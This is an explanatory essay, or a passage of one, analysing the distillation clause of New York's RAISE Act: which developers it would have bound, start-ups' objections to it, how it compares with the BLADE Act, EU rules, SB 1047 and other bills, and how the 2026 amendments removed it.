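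By 30 September OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Even with its own usage records, OpenAI took more than two months to go from Brockman's uncertainty to a public accusation, and New York's attorney general would have started with much less information.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims in late July, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that they had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run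 Global Times. These replies do not address the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described. But the point about American companies is relevant to New York's clause, which would have covered an American student of a Chinese teacher on the same terms as a Chinese student of an American one.

### The BLADE Act

In August, US senators from both parties responded with the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Like the House's model-theft bill, it targets "model extraction attacks" on closed models. It covers extraction only if it is unauthorised and either gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. The teacher's owner must also be an American person or company.

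The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers. It would publish their names and add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president would freeze their American assets. The US Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee on 5 August. Senator Bill Hagerty's office presented the bill as a way to stop adversaries from stealing American companies' intellectual property (*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026).

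The BLADE Act and New York's clause address the same subject but overlap less than one might expect. The table assumes that each student model meets the clause's other requirements.

| Student | New York's distillation clause | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's smaller version of its own model | Frontier model | Not an attack, because the owner agreed |
| A student of an open-weight model | Frontier model | Not an attack, because the bill protects only closed models |
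| An American rival's student, made against the terms of service | Frontier model | No sanctions, because they apply only to foreign persons |
| A Chinese rival's student of an American closed model, made against the terms | Frontier model | Sanctions |
| The same, but from a teacher below 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model | Sanctions |

The BLADE Act has no threshold for computing, cost or capability, so it avoids most of the difficulties of showing that a teacher qualifies. An official would need to show who extracted what, and whose rules they broke. But the bill regulates copying and imposes no safety duties on the developer of the copy. It would not require anyone to test the student or report an accident with it. If the student's weights are already public, sanctions against its developer would not make them safer to use.

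Proof would still be a problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), written about the House bill, recommends stronger evidentiary standards and asks federal agencies to develop standards for tracing extraction to its source. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed in October that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks. Better tracing could also have helped New York identify a student's teacher, but not determine how many operations were used to train the teacher.

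## Which developers the clause would have bound

A company could train a student model that met every part of the distillation clause and still have no duties under the Act. The clause determined only whether the model was a frontier model. The company had duties only if it also met the separate definition of "large developer". Some published summaries conflate the two definitions.

### The large-developer test

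Under section 1420(9) of the New York State Senate's final print, a large developer is a "person", usually a company, that has trained at least one frontier model and whose compute costs for such models total more than $100 million. Every duty in section 1421 falls on a large developer, and the attorney general can seek fines only for violations of that section.

Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) give the two definitions separately. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) merges them into one test, under which a company has to comply if it offers a model in New York and spent either more than $100 million training it or more than $5 million distilling it.

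The second half of that account is wrong under the Act's definitions. A model passes the large-model test only if its compute cost is above $100 million. A company that had trained one had therefore spent more than $100 million on a frontier model, and was a large developer because of that model alone. The distillation clause extended the company's duties to its smaller distilled models, which would otherwise have been outside the Act, but it did not affect whether the Act bound the company.

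A company that had never trained such a large model could become a large developer only through its distilled models. Only those that cost more than $5 million each counted, and their combined cost had to exceed $100 million. On The Cognitive Revolution, Bores gave the example of 20 distillations at $5 million each.

A company would need at most twenty students, since twenty models that each cost more than $5 million cost more than $100 million together. At the two higher costs estimated earlier, six students at $17 million each or two at $69 million each would be enough. One student could be enough if it cost over $100 million but used fewer than 10^26 operations. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, its training run would use between 5.8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

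The total has no time limit, and Bores confirmed that it is cumulative "over all time". A company that trained one qualifying $6 million student a year would pass $100 million in its seventeenth year. Models that don't qualify don't count toward the total.

Splitting the student models among subsidiaries would probably not have helped a developer avoid the clause, because the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Print A, in the New York State Legislature's copy, also directed courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. Print B dropped that rule, so the attorney general would have had to rely on the phrase "persons acting in concert".

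The bill may have covered only one large developer when the legislature passed it. Zvi, citing Epoch AI, wrote that month that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only model above 10^26 operations. If so, only xAI had passed the large-model test, and only models distilled from Grok 3 could have met the clause. A few weeks earlier, Bores had estimated that the number of companies covered was in the "single digits", or perhaps just into double digits. That estimate is more plausible as a count of companies that had spent $100 million on training of any kind.

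### The test applied to different developers

The table assumes that every student meets the bill's definition of knowledge distillation, that its teacher passed the large-model test, and that someone uses the model in New York.

| Developer | What it has trained | Frontier models? | Large developer? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | A $150 million model above 10^26 operations and an $8 million student of it | Both | Yes ($158 million) | For both models |
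| Start-up | One $6 million student | Yes | No ($6 million) | None |
| Firm with ten students | Ten at $9 million each | All ten | No ($90 million) | None |
| Firm with twenty students | Twenty at $5.1 million each | All twenty | Yes ($102 million) | For its frontier models |
| Firm with many cheap students | Thirty at $4 million each | None | No (nothing counts) | None |
| Foreign open-weight developer | One $7 million student | Yes | No ($7 million) | None |
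| The same developer, later | Fifteen such students | All fifteen | Yes ($105 million) | For its frontier models |
| University | $120 million of qualifying students, for academic research | Yes | No, because it is exempt | None |
| Buyer of full rights | Nothing, but it bought the laboratory's $8 million student | Yes | Yes, through the purchase | For the student it bought |

The firm with thirty cheap student models has spent more than the firm with twenty, yet it has no duties. None of its student models costs more than $5 million, so none is a frontier model and their cost does not count towards the total.

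The twenty-student firm became a large developer when it finished training the twentieth student, by which time customers may have been using the other nineteen for years. The pre-deployment duties apply "before deploying" a model, so the firm could argue that they did not cover the first nineteen, which it had already deployed lawfully. But "deploy" includes using a model or making it available, and the firm is still doing both. A court would probably have required a protocol for all twenty, though the bill allows no time to write one.

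Under section 1424, the Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. If the foreign developer offered one of its fifteen students there and kept the rest at home, it could dispute whether the other fourteen count towards the $100 million. The definition of a large developer has no geographical limit, which suggests that they do. But section 1424 limits the whole article, so the developer could argue that only the New York model counts. A cloud company in New York that hosts the developer's published weights has no duties, because it did not train the model.

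The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities only "to the extent that" they are doing academic research. A university that sold its student models commercially could lose the exemption, and a company founded by its professors would not have it. Few universities would need the exemption, since hardly any could spend $100 million on training frontier models. A state university might not need it however much it spent, because the definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which implies that government bodies are not persons under the Act.

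The definition's rule for buyers makes anyone who receives full intellectual property rights in a frontier model "the large developer" after the transfer. It refers to a transfer by "a person", not by a large developer, so if the start-up in the table sold its $6 million student outright, a literal reading would give the buyer duties that the start-up never had. A court would more likely have read the rule as passing on existing duties, since it is evidently meant to stop a large developer from selling a model to escape them. A cautious buyer would still have wanted legal advice first.

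### The duties for each small model

The clause would have required the frontier laboratory in the table to do for the $8 million student most of what it already had to do for its flagship. The laboratory could probably have used one safety and security protocol for both. The Act requires an annual review that accounts for changes to "their frontier models", and the plural suggests that one document can cover several.

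The testing would have been harder to share between the two models. The protocol has to describe how the developer will test whether "the frontier model" poses an unreasonable risk. The tests must consider whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software, and whether it could evade the control of its developer or user. The flagship's results don't settle these points for the student, because the student is cheaper to run and modify and may refuse fewer dangerous requests. The developer would have needed to test the student separately and keep the results.

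The laboratory would also have needed safeguards suited to the student, and a senior employee responsible for compliance. If the attorney general had asked for the protocol, the laboratory could have redacted only what federal law required. It could not have released the student if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the flagship was safe enough to sell.

Zvi expected the Act to cost such companies a tiny fraction of their overall spending. That seems right for the paperwork. The ban on risky releases could have cost a company far more, but only if its student model was dangerous.

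### The start-up objection

Eden makes the most detailed argument that the clause would have burdened small companies, a problem Eden calls "the knowledge distillation trap". Eden imagines a start-up with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation. It would have to write protocols for disasters that kill 100 people, review them every year and report incidents, all with a fraction of a large company's staff. Eden argues that a $1 million fine, though trivial for a technology giant, could threaten the start-up's survival.

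This reading has some merit. If the start-up's compute cost was even slightly above $5 million, the clause made its model a frontier model, the same label the Act gives the largest models in the world. Investors, insurers and business customers might have seen that label and asked the start-up to comply anyway. The start-up's compute cost at published prices could also have been much higher than its actual spending, since cloud companies often give start-ups discounts or free credits.

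But none of this gives the start-up a legal duty under section 1421, so the attorney general has no violation to fine. With $30 million in capital, it could have reached the $100 million threshold in section 1420(9) and become a large developer only by spending all of its capital on computing at 70% below published prices and using all of that computing in the final training runs of frontier models.

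Eden's mistake seems to come from combining two versions of the law. Eden takes the frontier-model definition from the passed text but takes the test for large developers, annual revenue above $500 million, from the agreed amendments. Even under that combination, the start-up is exempt because its revenue is far below the threshold. Eden notes the low revenue but mistakenly treats it as evidence that the clause reaches too far.

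The sponsors had answered this objection before Eden made it. When Labenz asked whether a developer below the spending thresholds could distil DeepSeek's R1 into a Llama model, Bores said yes. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported a similar worry from Anthropic's Jack Clark that the bill could pose a risk to "smaller companies". Gounardes replied that the bill was designed not to apply to them. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wrote that it did not apply to "smaller developers that modify existing frontier models".

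Encode also wrote that the bill applied only to "very large companies", which is less accurate. The test measures spending on computing, which can be high even at a company with few employees and no sales. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which reportedly does large training runs without earning revenue. Many people would call it a start-up, but the Act would have bound it if it had spent over $100 million on frontier models. It is safer to say that the Act exempted companies with modest computing budgets.

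### Other opponents

Few opponents of the bill mentioned distillation, although Labenz had predicted that it would be one of the "most fraught provisions". Hedger's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), written for the trade association NetChoice, gave Governor Hochul five reasons to reject the bill, including vague standards, liability for other people's misuse and compelled speech, but did not mention distillation. In a letter to legislative leaders, reproduced in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), New York venture capitalists objected mainly to compulsory audits and to liability for open-source developers. Print B removed the audit requirement eleven days later.

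The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the clause. Its *Protect New York's Tech Economy* says that the law covers distilled models costing "just $5 million", and so reaches "a broader swath of the ecosystem than the headline suggests". The clause does cover more models, but it covers more companies only if they spend more than $100 million on distilled models without ever training a giant one, which no start-up on an ordinary budget could do.

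The group also says, correctly, that the $100 million threshold applies to costs over a company's whole life, but it is wrong that these include all of the company's research and that "every startup will eventually be covered". Under the passed text, only the computing costs of final training runs for frontier models count. A start-up that spends decades building products on other companies' models, or training small models of its own from scratch, would still have a total of zero.

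A better objection is that the clause could harm start-ups indirectly. Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) argues that the Act would discourage large developers from offering the models that start-ups build on, especially open-source ones. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) and the AI Alliance's June letter make much the same point. The objection is most convincing for small distilled models, although none of the three applies it to them specifically. Start-ups can afford to run and adapt small open models, and the clause extended the Act's duties to the more expensive of these when a large developer made them from its flagship model.

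It is hard to say how much this would have mattered. A laboratory can't monitor a model once anyone can download it, so an openly released student model would have needed safeguards that still worked after release, unless its risk was low enough not to require them. Some laboratories might have kept a borderline model closed. But the duties for an ordinary small model were mostly testing and record-keeping, and a laboratory could have avoided those by keeping the student's compute cost at $5 million or less. Encode pointed out that the cybersecurity requirements covered only models within the developer's control. The opponents gave no example of a small model that the Act would have kept off the market.

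Zvi was harsher about the claim that the Act affected start-ups directly. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, had called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Zvi answered that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything.

### Reaching low-cost rivals

The $100 million threshold exempted start-ups, but it also exempted the low-cost rivals that the clause was written to cover. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that a future DeepSeek would face all of the bill's requirements if it had any business in New York. In the same conversation, he said that the bill did not apply to anyone who had not spent $100 million on training. Both statements can be true only if that future DeepSeek has spent that much.

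DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3 at $5.576 million. At that price, a company could train seventeen qualifying student models for about $95 million, and the eighteenth would make it a large developer. A newcomer that briefly trained existing open models to make its students would probably never become one, because students below the $5 million floor don't count toward the total.

The clause was better suited to Bores's other concern, a rich company that keeps each of its models under 10^26 operations. Such a company might pass $100 million with a handful of student models. The clause would also eventually have covered a successful imitator, because the total never resets. In June 2025, when Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro how the market might look by 2029, it predicted about six American companies training frontier models and about six more making distillations above $5 million, starting with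 Cohere. Under the two definitions, all twelve companies in that guess would have had frontier models, but the six distillers would have had duties only if their own totals passed $100 million.

The clause could have worked against the fairness that Bores wanted. Suppose a leading laboratory and a newcomer each spend $6 million to make equally capable students from the same teacher. Under the clause, only the laboratory would have to test its student, record the results and hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable. Without the clause, neither company would have had duties for its student, so the clause gave newcomers an advantage in small models. The safety case for the clause is stronger, since a leading laboratory's small models may reach many millions of people, but these laboratories were already doing most of this testing.

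Many people still saw the clause as a measure against China. When Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text in December 2025, a source who had seen the proposal told the journalist Lapowsky, writing for Transformer, "They just let China off the hook." Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed requirements for future models from foreign companies like DeepSeek among the provisions Hochul had cut. But even the passed text would not have covered a Chinese company that spent as little as DeepSeek said it had.

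A Chinese company that had spent over $100 million on frontier models would have had legal duties, but New York might not have been able to enforce them. Eden argues that the attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect fines from a developer with no American presence. This criticism is stronger than the one about start-ups, and it applies best to a developer that only publishes its weights. If a company sells through American app stores or cloud services, a court could stop those sales.

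Enforcement aside, lowering the $100 million threshold enough to bind a developer for one model like V3 would have bound many well-funded start-ups too. DeepSeek's reported spending on V3 was about the same as the $5 million that Eden's imaginary start-up spent on distillation.

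## Other ways a law can reach distilled models

In New York, whether the law covers a small distilled model depends on its teacher model. Other laws and proposals base coverage on an adjusted count of computational operations, where the model's weights came from, what the model can do or how much its developer spends.

To see how much the results differ, suppose a developer trains a student from scratch with 3 × 10^24 operations, using answers from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26, and the student keeps most of the teacher's abilities. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, compute costs about $5.2 million for the student and about $520 million for the teacher. The student's compute cost is only just above the floor in New York's clause, so the student is a frontier model if its capabilities count as similar to the teacher's.

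### Adjusting the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that when a developer uses distillation, the compute threshold should be lowered by the same factor as the compute saved. They estimate that factor at up to about ten. A tenfold reduction would lower the American threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and the European one from 10^25 to 10^24. The example student is below the lowered American threshold but above the lowered European one. To cover it, the American threshold would have to be lowered by a factor of more than 33, and only the most optimistic of the estimates discussed earlier is that high.

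This rule is much easier to apply than New York's. The developer needs to know only its own operation count and whether it is distilling, both of which it knows before training starts. It does not need to find out what the teacher cost. The rule could also cover a student whose teacher is below the threshold or is itself a distilled model, which the New York clause could not.

The proposal's weakness is that it lowers the threshold tenfold for every distilled model, no matter how much compute distillation saves. A student that needs only 2.5 times less compute because of distillation and is trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 2.8 × 10^25, but the rule treats it like one trained with more than 10^26. The proposal also sets no minimum amount of distillation, so a developer that mixed a few of a teacher's answers into a huge training set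 might face the lower threshold. Since many developers now train on some AI-generated text, the lower threshold could become the normal one.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought regulators could cope, because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. They acknowledge in a footnote that the number could grow significantly, since distillation is cheap. For example, a team of six developed the distilled model Orca.

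### The European Union's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties. A model that can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The example student is well above that threshold. The heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk", normally those whose cumulative training compute is above 10^25 operations.

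"Cumulative" covers more than the final training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. If the training data includes AI-generated text that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including any text the provider discarded. The provider need not count the operations used to train the teacher model.

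The teacher's 3 × 10^26 training operations therefore do not count, but the operations it uses to generate answers for the student do. Suppose the student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. It needs another 7 × 10^24 to reach the threshold. A teacher with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so it would have to generate 3.5 trillion tokens, about a third of the student's training text. If the developer kept only one answer in ten, 350 billion tokens of kept text would be enough.

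New York's clause, by contrast, depended on the teacher's training compute, and its calculation of the student's cost probably left out generating the teacher's answers. The EU method measures more of the work that went into the student but reveals less about where the student's abilities came from. A rival would also find it hard to apply without knowing how many parameters the teacher uses, though the guidelines accept a provider's best estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%.

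The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible text, because a provider may be unable to tell generated text apart from other public text. This exception creates an odd incentive, since a developer could lower its count by using a published collection of a teacher's answers, or perhaps by publishing a collection it generated from the teacher.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) advises that providers of distilled and quantised models must take into account the operations used to create the original. This is fair for a quantised copy, which keeps the original's weights. For a distilled student, it conflicts with the guidelines' annex, which lists training a teacher among the things a provider may leave out.

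The EU rules may still reach a student model that a laboratory distills from its own flagship. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. They treat a provider's further development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, which starts with its large pre-training run. If the student is a later stage of the flagship, the duties that apply to the flagship also apply to the student. But the example student had its own large pre-training run, which suggests that it is a separate model. The guidelines are not binding and leave such cases to individual assessment.

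### Students built on someone else's model

The EU's compute count is stricter than New York's for students that start from an existing model, as most do, because the provider must add the operations that went into that model. The EU count for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would include the 3.5 × 10^24 operations that Alibaba used to train the Qwen model it started from.

But the Commission normally treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the result only if the company's own training used more than a third of the original's compute. A third of 3.5 × 10^24 is about 1.2 × 10^24, and DeepSeek's training on R1's answers probably took hundreds of times less. DeepSeek would therefore have had no provider's duties for that student, and it would probably also have been below New York's cost floor.

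The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. DLA Piper objects that institutions have already changed open models' capabilities materially with far less. Pistillo and Villalobos also prefer a lower figure for fine-tuning, 15% of the original compute. They start from a published scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they consider statistically detectable is a 2% fall in loss, which requires

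$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times the original compute, or 14.4% more.

Even a threshold of 15% of the original compute would be far too high to cover DeepSeek's student. The scaling law describes the gains from additional ordinary training, but a strong teacher's worked solutions can improve a model's reasoning with far fewer operations. Any threshold based on a share of the original compute will tend to exclude distillation that uses little compute and cover long, unremarkable retraining.

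### Designation, and lighter duties for similar models

The operation count only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Act's actual test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a student could in principle qualify whatever its count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Designation would suit the example student because nobody would have to trace its teacher. The main drawback is that a designated model's heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, and by then people may already have downloaded the weights.

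Providers can also challenge the presumption. If a large number of discarded answers pushes a weak student above 10^25, its developer can submit benchmark results to show that it is far less capable than the most advanced models. The duties continue while the Commission decides. No fixed level of ability determines the outcome, because the Commission expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change as models improve. In New York, by contrast, a teacher model would have remained a frontier model however far it fell behind newer ones.

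Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. The compute threshold is therefore likely to keep deciding most cases.

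A model that already has the heavier duties can have them reduced if it resembles another model. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) normally requires independent outside evaluation, but a provider can avoid this if its model has a safe equivalent (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). The provider must show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and comparable benchmark results are part of the evidence (encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The provider of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" can also be excused from publishing summaries of the model's safety documents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

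In New York, similarity to a large model could bring a student within the Act, while in Europe it can spare a student some of its testing. The European rule makes sense for a laboratory that has thoroughly tested its flagship and distils a weaker version with the same safeguards. A rival that copied the flagship would struggle to use the exemption without the owner's test results. The danger is that a provider relies too much on benchmarks, since two models can score alike on general tests but respond very differently to a request for help with a weapon.

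### Copies and fine-tuned versions in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the nearest model for New York's definition. Its "covered models" included those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". New York kept most of this and replaced the second part of the definition. In California that part covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. (CSIS gives the first figure as 10^25, but the bill's wording, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, is three times that.)

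At the illustrative price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $52 million, so the $10 million condition would rarely have mattered until computing became much cheaper. Copies with less fine-tuning counted as "covered model derivatives", as did unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The bill's disputed shutdown provision applied to derivatives as well as originals.

The example student would have been in neither category, because it is not a copy of its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the part of the derivative definition covering copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" could have included distillation. That seems doubtful for a student with its own new weights. It is more plausible if the developer prunes the teacher and then retrains what remains, since the result began as a copy.

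A rule that covers copies of a model's weights is easier to enforce than one that covers models trained on its answers. Before training, a developer already knows whose weights it is starting from, and an investigator can compare the two models' weights if both are available. But the rule misses capable students that learned from a model's answers without copying its weights, and it includes copies that are no more dangerous than the original. Newsom raised the first problem in his veto message, quoted by CSIS, when he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill targeted, or more dangerous.

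### Testing what the model can do

An earlier draft of SB 1047 was closer to a capability test. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it covered models trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. The comparison would use common benchmarks of general performance.

The wording fits a distilled student poorly because it required the expected performance to follow from the quantity of computing power, and 3 × 10^24 operations alone would not lead anyone to expect frontier performance. The student's developer could argue that it expected good results because of the teacher. The attorney general could reply that the developer knew how it would use those operations and what they would produce.

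The comparison was also hard to make because no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. A developer would have had to predict the scores of a hypothetical model from scaling trends. And because the draft fixed the standard at 2024, improvements in training would have brought in more and more models that were no longer near the frontier.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or Secure AI Act, in the US Senate on 21 July. It covers a model, or a system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The definition does not include computing power. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains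 that a board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and periodically reassess them.

If the example student performed well enough on those tests, the bill would cover it regardless of who made it, what it cost and where its abilities came from. The developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day for not doing so. The bill would not let the government block the release or order changes.

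This is the most direct way to reach a dangerous student model, and it avoids every difficulty with defining distillation, but it gives the developer the least certainty. A company can't be sure of its model's status until it has trained and tested the model, and the tests may have changed since training began. It then has to add the 21 days to its release plans.

The words "could be modified" would cover a distilled student whose developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, if a user could easily undo that training. They could also cover a fairly harmless open model, since the chemistry experiment described earlier suggests that many such models could become more dangerous with further training. The number of models the bill covered would depend on how much modification the board assumed in its tests. If the board assumed none, its tests would miss abilities that a little training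 can bring out.

### Looking at the company

Under the federal FRONTIER Act, a developer's revenue and spending matter only after the model has met a compute test. Transformer reported in December that Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill; the definitions here are from the text of 22 July. That text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) contains no distillation test and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to a preceding model.

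A "large frontier developer" must have trained, or begun to train, such a model. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The upper tier, for "very large" developers, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test is much broader than New York's compute cost because it includes evaluation, security and failed training runs.

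The example student is outside the bill even if the largest company in the industry makes it. The company's safety framework has to apply to each of its frontier models, and the student isn't one. A company that spent $1 billion training only such students would have no duties either, because it would never have trained a frontier model. Developers can determine from their own records whether the bill applies before training starts, but the rule that makes this possible also leaves capable students entirely outside the bill.

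Officials could not correct this by regulation, because the bill allows them only to raise the thresholds. The bill requires them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but when distillation lets a developer do more with less computing, it would usually make sense to lower the thresholds.

Michigan's H.B. 4668 relies on spending alone. According to CSIS, the bill applies where a developer has spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. The example student would be covered if its developer had spent that much, regardless of how the student was made. The bill would also cover a harmless model from such a developer if its computing cost more than $5 million, but it would not cover a student from a company that spent $90 million a year on computing.

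| Rule | Does it cover the example student? | What the developer must know | When it can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's distillation clause | Yes, if the capabilities are similar | The teacher's operations and cost, and how the two models compare | After training |
| Threshold lowered tenfold to 10^25 | No | Its own operations, and whether it is distilling | Before training |
| EU cumulative count | Only if generating the answers took more than 7 × 10^24 operations | Its own operations and those spent on generating text | Usually before training |
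| EU designation | If the Commission designates it | How the model compares with the most advanced ones | When the Commission informs it |
| SB 1047, final text | No | Whose weights it started from, and its own operations and costs | Before training |
| SB 1047, earlier draft | Unclear | What scores to expect | Before training, as a forecast |
| Secure AI Act | If it performs well enough on the board's tests | Its test results, and what modification could add | After training |
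| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | Its own operations, revenue and spending | Before training |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668 | If the developer spent over $100 million in a year | Its own spending | Usually before training |

### Whether other states copied the clause

CSIS compares six state bills on frontier AI and describes a distillation test in only one, the earlier version of New York's bill. Massachusetts' S. 2630 follows California's later law, SB 53, which combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The figures in Michigan's bill are the closest to New York's, and CSIS thinks both states had DeepSeek-R1 in mind.

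CSIS doubts that naming distillation was wise, because another technique might produce small models that are just as dangerous and the clause would not apply to them. Its own example, R1, supports this concern. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but DeepSeek built it mainly by reinforcement learning, so a clause about distillation might not have covered the model that caused the alarm, even if its thresholds had been low enough.

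CSIS would prefer Michigan to drop its $5 million test and let officials designate small models individually, as the EU does. California considered a weaker version of this while drafting SB 53. The attorney general could have reported to the legislature that smaller developers were creating substantial catastrophic risk, but covering them would have required a new law. Legislators would have had the final decision, but passing a law could easily have taken longer than the model's useful life.

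## How the clause was removed and what the present law covers

New York removed the distillation test from the RAISE Act when it replaced the act's text with a version that borrows most of the wording of California's SB 53. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no distillation test.

### From a veto threat to a new text

Late in 2025 Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire RAISE Act with California's law or veto it. According to MultiState, she and Bores then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. She signed the original bill on 19 December, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists her approval memo, number 76, as the last action on it. The law firm Cooley reports that she raised concerns about the bill in the memo. Davis Polk, another law firm, says she signed on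 the condition that amendments bringing the Act closer to California's law be formally passed.

Legislators put the agreed changes into companion bills. The Assembly bill, A9449, appeared the day before the 2026 session opened, and the Senate bill, S8828, followed two days later. PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* tracks S8828 and shows that it met little resistance. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January. The Assembly substituted it for A9449 and passed it on 11 March. It reached Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it a week later.

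### Why the clause went

The public reason for the amendments was consistency with California. Loring, writing for the law firm Jones Walker in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), quotes the aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". That aim explains the amendments as a whole, including the rewritten definitions, but neither Cooley nor MultiState gives a separate reason for dropping distilled models.

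The amending bill doesn't give a reason for removing the clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S8828, opens with ten legislative findings on matters such as transparency, incident reports and catastrophic risk, but none mentions distillation or small models. The drafters repealed the entire article that contained the clause and wrote a new one, so they didn't have to strike the clause out separately.

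The loss was not simply an accident, though. The negotiators kept or added several provisions that California's law lacks, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The sponsors' December announcement on the New York State Senate's website lists these provisions, and distilled models are not among them. Axios also noted the omission at the time, including coverage of future models from companies like DeepSeek among the provisions Hochul had cut. Most likely, the clause was removed along with the old text, and nobody with influence over the negotiations fought hard enough to save it. It is unclear whether Hochul's office objected to the clause in particular.

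### Eight days in March

The passed text was to take effect "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law". Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so the ninetieth day, not counting the day of signing, was 19 March 2026. The bill that changed the effective date reached her a day later, on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March.

On a plain reading, the original RAISE Act, including its distillation clause, was in force from 19 to 26 March. Law firms had been giving 1 January 2027 as the effective date since the winter. Alston & Bird, for example, gave that date while noting that the final version had not been released. But the date came from an agreement between Hochul and legislative leaders. Only the amending bill could postpone the statute, and it was not yet law.

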